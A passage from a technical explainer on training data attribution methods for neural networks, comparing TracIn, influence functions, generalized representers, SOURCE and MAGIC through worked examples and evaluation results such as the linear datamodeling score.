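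This shows that the approximation tracked the losses well from step to step, but a constant error in scale doesn't affect correlation. In the example with two copies of (2, 3), the first-order formula overstates the change in loss at every step by a third, yet its correlation with the actual changes is exactly 1. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the scores still add up to the total fall in loss.

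On the same MNIST model, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the final checkpoint did, as in the running example. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, particularly if the loss was falling quickly around them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the kinds of mislabelled images that ranked highest varied by checkpoint. They included many deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, while trucks were prominent at the 150th. The researchers attribute this to the network learning different classes at different times.

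The most prominent result is in finding wrong labels. The researchers first trained a 56-layer image network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which the network gave the highest probability. After retraining the network on the altered labels, they ranked the training images by self-influence, which is each image's TracIn score for itself. They computed the scores from only the last layer, using a checkpoint every 30 passes through the data. The first 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with under 50% for each of two rival methods and 20% for a random ranking.

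Influence functions, one alternative to TracIn, use the curvature of the loss at the final weights to estimate the effect of removing a training example. Representer points, the other alternative, express the output of a retrained last layer as a kernel machine over the training examples. Both methods assume that training reached a stationary point, so they are at a disadvantage when it stopped earlier.

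Self-influence, however, is a restricted test of TracIn. When the query is the training example itself, the score becomes

Σⱼ ηⱼ ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖²

This is large for any example whose loss gradient stays large at the checkpoints, as we'd expect for a mislabeled example that the network is slow to fit. The result shows that gradients from several points in training help find label errors. It doesn't test whether TracIn finds the training examples responsible for a prediction on a different image.

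### Should an example have one importance for all queries?

The length of the gradient also affects scores between different examples. A dot product can be large because two gradients point in similar directions or because one of them is very long. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe how examples that the model predicts badly can therefore seem influential for every query. The TracIn paper excludes misclassified training examples from the results of a text classification demonstration for this reason. Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction. This often gives more informative rankings, but the scores no longer measure shares of a change in loss.

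In *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) propose axioms that lead instead to separating an example's overall importance from its similarity to the query. Here φ(i → x) denotes the score of training example i for query x.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores of all training examples add up to the prediction f(x). |
| Self-explanation | An example that scores zero for itself scores zero for every query. |
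| Symmetric zero | If example i scores zero for example j, then j scores zero for i, provided that both have non-zero scores for themselves. |
| Symmetric cycle | Multiplying the scores around any loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions. |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the query can't cause a jump in the score. |
| Irreducibility | The matrix of scores among any set of training examples has a determinant of at least zero. |

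Their theorem states that an explanation satisfies all the axioms except efficiency if and only if

φ(i → x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

where K is a continuous kernel and αᵢ, the global importance of example i, doesn't depend on the query. They call such explanations generalized representers.

The proof relies mainly on the symmetric cycle axiom. If the scores have the required form, φ(i → j)/φ(j → i) must equal the ratio of the two examples' importances, αᵢ/αⱼ. We can therefore give one example an importance of 1 and find the others by multiplying these ratios along a chain of examples. The cycle axiom guarantees that every chain leading to an example gives it the same importance. Dividing each score by the importance of its training example then leaves a symmetric function, and the irreducibility axiom is meant to make that function positive semi-definite.

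As written, the irreducibility axiom is too strong. For a set with one example, the determinant is φ(i → i), so the axiom forbids any example from having a negative score for itself. That excludes negative importances, which the theorem allows and kernel classifiers routinely give to examples of the negative class. The theorem works if the condition applies to the kernel after dividing out the importances.

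Adding the efficiency axiom gives f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x), which is a kernel machine in the strict sense, with zero bias. Having one importance per example and scores that add up to the whole prediction therefore requires the model to be a kernel machine. If it isn't one for the chosen kernel, Tsai and colleagues fit the closest kernel machine and explain that instead.

#### Where TracIn falls

TracIn's original score, which explains a loss, satisfies the theorem's five axioms if we treat labelled examples as the inputs. The loss path kernel and its checkpoint version are both true kernels, and every example has an importance of 1. The scores add up to the fall in the query's loss rather than to the prediction, and in the checkpoint version they do so only approximately. Because the importances are all equal, like Bell and colleagues' coefficients, they don't show which examples mattered.

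Tsai and colleagues examine the version that explains an output:

φ(i → x) = −Σⱼ ηⱼ ℓ′ᵢ(j) Kⱼ(xᵢ, x)

where j again runs over the checkpoints. Each term is an importance multiplied by a kernel, but both factors change from one checkpoint to the next, so in general the sum doesn't reduce to a single product. They regard it as an extension of their framework to several kernels.

The sum reduces to one product if all the examples' loss derivatives shrink in proportion. If ℓ′ᵢ(j) = aᵢ g(j), where g is never negative and is the same for every example, then −aᵢ is the importance and the remaining sum is a true kernel. The sum also reduces to one product if the kernel changes only in scale. Real training often meets neither condition, because networks fit some examples early and others late while the tangent kernel changes shape.

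A defender of path-based scores could reject the symmetric cycle axiom, along with symmetric zero. Both require influence between two examples to be mutual, apart from a fixed difference in importance. Suppose training in the running example stops at about T = 0.147. By then, the updates from (−1, 0) have raised and then lowered the prediction at x = 1, with a net effect of zero, while the updates from (1, 2) have raised the prediction at x = −1 by 0.189. This violates the symmetric zero axiom, yet both numbers correctly describe the run. The scores, like the loss-weighted path kernel, are asymmetric because the errors at the two training points change differently over time.

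Rejecting these axioms means losing the single ranking of the training data that applies to every query. It also means storing several checkpoints, whereas a generalized representer needs only one number per training example and one kernel.

Tsai and colleagues compared the two approaches on four two-class tasks, using small three-layer convolutional networks. Their "tracking" method sums an example's loss derivatives over training to get its importance, then multiplies that by the final tangent kernel. In the running example, the importances are 0.970 for (1, 2) and −0.105 for (−1, 0), which gives scores of 4.300 and 0.256 at x = 2. These are much larger than the actual contributions, 2.304 and 0.078, because the tangent kernel grew after training had removed most of the error.

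To compare methods, they removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those whose scores for a test example were most negative, and retrained the network. A good method should find examples whose removal raises the network's output for that test example. The table gives the average rise with its 95% confidence interval.

| Task | TracInCP, seven checkpoints | Tracking, final tangent kernel |
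|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.20 ± 0.52 | 3.52 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.84 ± 0.20 | 3.26 ± 0.19 |
| Toxic comments | 1.59 ± 0.23 | 2.08 ± 0.23 |
| News topics | 2.18 ± 0.27 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |

A single importance per example did better on three of the four tasks, although the intervals overlap for MNIST and news topics. The history of training still mattered, since importances based only on the final loss derivatives reached 2.81 instead of 3.26 with the same kernel on CIFAR-10. The two text models used Adam, which doesn't match the plain TracIn formula. The test measures the effect of removing examples, so it shows which scores are useful for choosing what to remove, but not which ones best describe the examples' contributions to the original run.

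## An example's contribution and the effect of removing it

Tsai and colleagues judged attribution scores by removing training examples and retraining. TracIn and the path-kernel formula divide the change in loss or output during a single training run among the examples used in that run. Retraining without an example produces a second run, so the effect of removing the example can differ from its contribution to the first run, even when the training set contains no duplicate examples.

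### Retraining without each point

The running example, f(x) = uvx + c trained on (1, 2) and (−1, 0) up to T = 1, is small enough to retrain. Without (−1, 0), the gradient-flow equations for the slope p and the intercept c become

dp/dt = 2p(2 − p − c)

dc/dt = 2 − p − c

Solving them numerically from the same starting weights gives a slope of 0.707 and an intercept of 0.978, compared with 0.858 and 0.865 in the full run. The prediction at x = 2 is then 2.393 instead of 2.582.

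| Point | Contribution at x = 2 | Prediction without the point | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.304 | 0.236 | 2.345 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.078 | 2.393 | 0.189 |
| Sum | 2.382 | | 2.534 |

The contributions add up to the total change from training. The removal effects add up to 0.152 more than that, and the removal effect of (−1, 0) is more than twice its contribution.

The path-kernel formula also holds for the shorter run, so we can account for the gap exactly. Both runs start from the same prediction, which means that

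removal effect of m = contribution of m + Σ_{i≠m} (contribution of i with m − contribution of i without m)

In the run without (−1, 0), the point (1, 2) contributes 2.193, which is 0.111 less than in the full run. Adding 0.111 to 0.078 gives 0.189. The point (1, 2) contributes less because (−1, 0) no longer steepens the line. The tangent kernel between the inputs 2 and 1 is 4p + 1, which ends at 4.43 in the full run and 3.83 in the shorter one. Removing one example changes all later weights, and therefore the gradients and loss derivatives of every other example.

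An example's contribution and its removal effect can have opposite signs. If both runs continue until they fit their data perfectly, (−1, 0) has a contribution of −0.008, but removing it lowers the prediction at x = 2 from 3 to 2.901, so its removal effect is +0.099. Anyone who used the contribution to forecast the effect of deleting the point would expect the prediction to rise slightly.

### Following a small change through training

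Retraining once per example is too slow for most models, so researchers estimate the effect of removing an example by differentiating through the training steps. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara brought this technique, called unrolled differentiation, to data attribution in 2019. The version here follows *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), but uses the whole data set at each step.

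Multiply the loss of example m by 1 + ε, so that ε = 0 gives the actual run and ε = −1 removes the example. One step of gradient descent is then

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η [Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ_k) + ε ∇ℓ_m(θ_k)]

Let D_k be the derivative of θ_k with respect to ε at ε = 0. Differentiating the step gives

D_{k+1} = (I − ηH_k) D_k − η ∇ℓ_m(θ_k)

where H_k is the Hessian of the total loss at step k. The last term is the push that example m gives the weights at this step. The first term carries earlier pushes forward, and it contains the Hessian because a shift in the weights changes the gradients of all the examples. The starting weights don't depend on ε, so D₀ = 0. Applying the equation K times gives

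D_K = −η Σₖ M_k ∇ℓ_m(θ_k), with M_k = (I − ηH_{K−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{k+1})

To first order, the removal effect on the prediction at x is the dot product of D_K with the query's final gradient:

removal effect ≈ −η Σₖ ℓ′_m(k) ∇f_K(x)ᵀ M_k ∇f_k(x_m)

This formula becomes TracIn's score for an output if we replace the matrix M_k with the identity and take the query's gradient at step k instead of at the end of training. HyDRA (2021) makes only the first change. TracIn's score measures how much a step moves the prediction at that moment. With M_k and the final gradient, the formula measures how much the step changes the final prediction, after later training has reduced or amplified its effect.

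The two-weight model f(x) = wx + c shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it takes ten steps on copies of the example (2, 3), with learning rate 0.1. Every step halves the remaining error, so the first step raises the prediction at x = 1 by 0.9 and the tenth by only 0.0018. But skipping any one of the ten steps lowers the final prediction by the same 0.0018, because the other nine still remove nearly all the error. The formula with M_k gives exactly this number for the first step, because each of the nine later steps halves what remains of the initial 0.9 increase, leaving 0.0018.

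In the running example, training from the start of the run to T = 1 multiplies a small initial increase in the slope by 1.35 and one in the intercept by 0.14. For increases made halfway through the run, the factors are 0.49 and 0.37. An example's contribution uses a factor of 1 for every change, whenever it occurs.

Including these factors gives first-order removal effects of 1.179 for (1, 2) and 0.063 for (−1, 0), which are further from the true removal effects than the contributions are. The derivative describes small changes in an example's weight, and removing one of two training points is a large change. If training runs to a perfect fit, both first-order effects are zero, because the model reaches the line x + 1 for any positive weights on the two points.

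### When the identity matrix is harmless

Bae and colleagues also work out what happens over a stretch of K steps in which the Hessian and the example's gradient stay roughly constant. The pushes then form a geometric series. In a direction of weight space where the loss has curvature σ, the sum multiplies the example's gradient by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

TracIn multiplies it by ηK in every direction. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps.

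| Curvature σ | Factor with the Hessian | TracIn's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 |

Replacing the product with the identity therefore causes little error if ηKσ is small in the directions that matter to the query. This happens when few or small steps follow the example, or when the loss is nearly flat in those directions. Even when the error is larger, a ranking of examples can still be accurate if later training shrinks all their effects by about the same factor.

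When training is long and curvature is high, the factor approaches 1/σ. Multiplying a gradient by 1/σ in each direction is the same as multiplying it by the inverse Hessian, as influence functions do. TracIn suits models early in training, and influence functions suit converged models.

### Methods that keep the product

SOURCE, the method Bae and colleagues propose, covers both cases. It divides training into a few segments and averages the Hessian and the gradients over the checkpoints in each. The factor above gives an example's effect at the end of its segment, and each later segment multiplies that effect by e^(−ηKσ). In their experiments, they used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which makes its curvatures and their directions easy to compute. SOURCE takes roughly as much computation as running influence functions once for each checkpoint.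 It estimates an example's average effect over random batches, so it doesn't require a record of exactly when training used that example.

That timing is the subject of Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They ask how the final loss would change if training had skipped an example at one particular step and left everything else alone, including the order of the data. Large language models often see each example only once, so the step at which they see it can matter a great deal. To estimate the answer, they replace the Hessian with a sum built from the training examples' loss gradients g. Each example then gets a vector V, which they compute backwards from the last step:

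V_m = η g_m − η Σ_z (g_z · g_m) V_z

where the sum runs over all examples z that training uses at later steps. The dot product of V_m with the query's final loss gradient estimates the removal effect. Later examples with gradients similar to g_m reduce V_m, so an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow it.

Wang and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining a small network on MNIST with individual examples removed and the batch order unchanged. The rank correlation with the true effects was high for their estimates and very weak for influence functions. They also trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, on 1% of a large text collection. Examples from a brief period at the start of training strongly influenced the final model. Influence was then much lower for a long period before rising gradually towards the end.

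In another test, Wang and colleagues used an exact copy of a training text as the query for the language model GPT-2. After one pass through the data, the most influential example was a different text, about the history of a war. The training copy of the query ranked first after the second and third passes. One limitation is that the derivation assumes stochastic gradient descent, which they use as a stand-in for Adam.

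*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to every example's weight, without approximating the Hessian. It does this by working backwards through the training steps, including Adam's updates. This requires the model's parameters from every step. To save memory, the algorithm stores only some checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them when it needs the rest, as described in *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for training robots.

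MAGIC also fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. If these vary, two runs on identical data can produce different models, and no method could predict the difference from the data. Earlier methods therefore predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, while MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one processor for a small CIFAR-10 network. Total computation grows in proportion to the number of queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method meant to recover such derivatives for many queries at once.

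The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight doesn't make the derivative jump. Many standard procedures aren't. Ilyas and Engstrom could often fix this by starting from a model that had already trained for a few hundred steps, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

### Testing scores against retrained models

The usual test of how well attribution scores predict retraining is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data, all of the same size, and retrain the model on each. For a given query, let F_j be the output of the model trained on S_j, averaged over several runs, and let G_j be the sum of the scores of the examples in S_j. Then

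LDS = rank correlation between (F₁, …, F_M) and (G₁, …, G_M)

averaged over many queries. A value of 1 means that the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order. The test takes a lot of computation: for their regression tasks, Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets of each size and 100 runs per subset, or 10,000 trained networks.

The LDS depends only on order, so doubling all the scores or adding a constant to each leaves it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether contributions add up to the total change in a prediction.

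Bae and colleagues' results fit the curvature argument. Influence functions did better than TracIn on models trained close to convergence. TracIn did better when they trained networks for only three passes through data with 30% of the labels or targets corrupted. SOURCE had the highest LDS in both settings when every method used a single training run, but it no longer had the highest LDS on CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten runs. All the methods did much worse when the subsets left out only one example, because random variation between runs hides such a small effect.

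*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) gives more recent figures that include TracIn. The table shows the average LDS over five runs for six of the methods compared in the paper. TRAK uses randomly projected gradients to approximate retraining. The surrogate models learn to predict the output directly from which items a subset contains.

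| Method | Modular addition | Modular quadratic | Sentiment prompts | Coin-flip prompts | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| TracIn | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| TRAK | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SOURCE | 0.22 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.27 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Kernel surrogate | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

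TracIn beats SOURCE on two of the three tasks they share, although the differences are within the variation between runs. This doesn't contradict Bae and colleagues, because the two papers test attribution on different kinds of items. In the robot test, each item is one of ten tasks that a single model learns together. In the prompt tests, each item is a worked example in a language model's prompt, so removing one requires no retraining.

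The kernel surrogate is a kernel machine in the strict sense, but its inputs are subsets of the items rather than individual model inputs. Unlike a sum of scores, it can represent interactions between items. The two copies of (2, 3) in the first section are an example. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both does, so no pair of fixed scores can add up correctly in every case.

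On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for subsets that left out 1% of the training data, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. Its accuracy fell as the share of data left out rose to 20%, as we'd expect from a first-order estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and influence functions but not with TracIn. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the retrained models all shared the same initial weights and data order, which favours MAGIC over methods designed to predict an average over runs.

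TracIn has the opposite mismatch in an ordinary LDS test. Zhang, Deng and colleagues point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) that the LDS evaluates a training procedure in general, while TracIn explains a single run. Their experiments also show that a method can do well on the LDS without using any information from the training run. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia text and computed TRAK scores before and after. The scores from before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 from afterwards. TracIn scores from randomly initialised image models also had an LDS above zero. A positive LDS is therefore not evidence that a score describes an example's contribution.

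### Copies and near-copies

The TracIn paper argues that contributions are the better measure when the training data contain copies or near-copies, because deleting one copy is likely to have no effect even though the copies together are influential. The two copies of (2, 3) were an extreme case of this.

The problem can arise even without a perfect fit. If we replace each training point in the running example with 100 copies, each with 1/100 of the original loss, the weights follow the same path as before, and each copy of (1, 2) contributes 0.023 to the prediction at x = 2. Removing one of these copies lowers the prediction by only about 0.012, because the other 99 partly make up for it. The 100 separate removal effects add up to about 1.2, but removing all 100 copies at once lowers the prediction by 2.345. The copies' contributions add up to 2.304, which is much closer to the effect of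 removing them all.

For (−1, 0), however, the copies' total contribution is 0.078, while the effect of removing all of them is 0.189. Contributions are therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of removing a group. Measuring that effect directly requires deciding which examples belong to the group, then retraining without them. Identifying the group is easy for exact copies but much harder for paraphrases of the same news story.

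The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide credit among copies. To compute it, we add the training examples one at a time, retrain after each addition, and average the change in the prediction from adding each example over every possible order. In the running example with its original two points, (1, 2) raises the prediction at x = 2 by 2.193 if we add it first and by 2.345 if we add it second, so its Shapley value is 2.269. The value for (−1, 0) is 0.113, and the two add up to 2.382, the same total as the contributions. Each of the two copies of (2, 3) gets 0.9, which also equals its contribution.

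A measure based on retraining, such as the Shapley value, can also add up to the total change and give credit to duplicate examples. But the Shapley value requires training on many different subsets, and it averages over training sets that the actual run didn't use, so it doesn't describe how that run reached its prediction.

Copies also complicate the patient's deletion request from the first section. A removal effect of zero is correct for deleting one of two identical records, but the hospital has to remove both if the patient wants the model to stop relying on the information in them.
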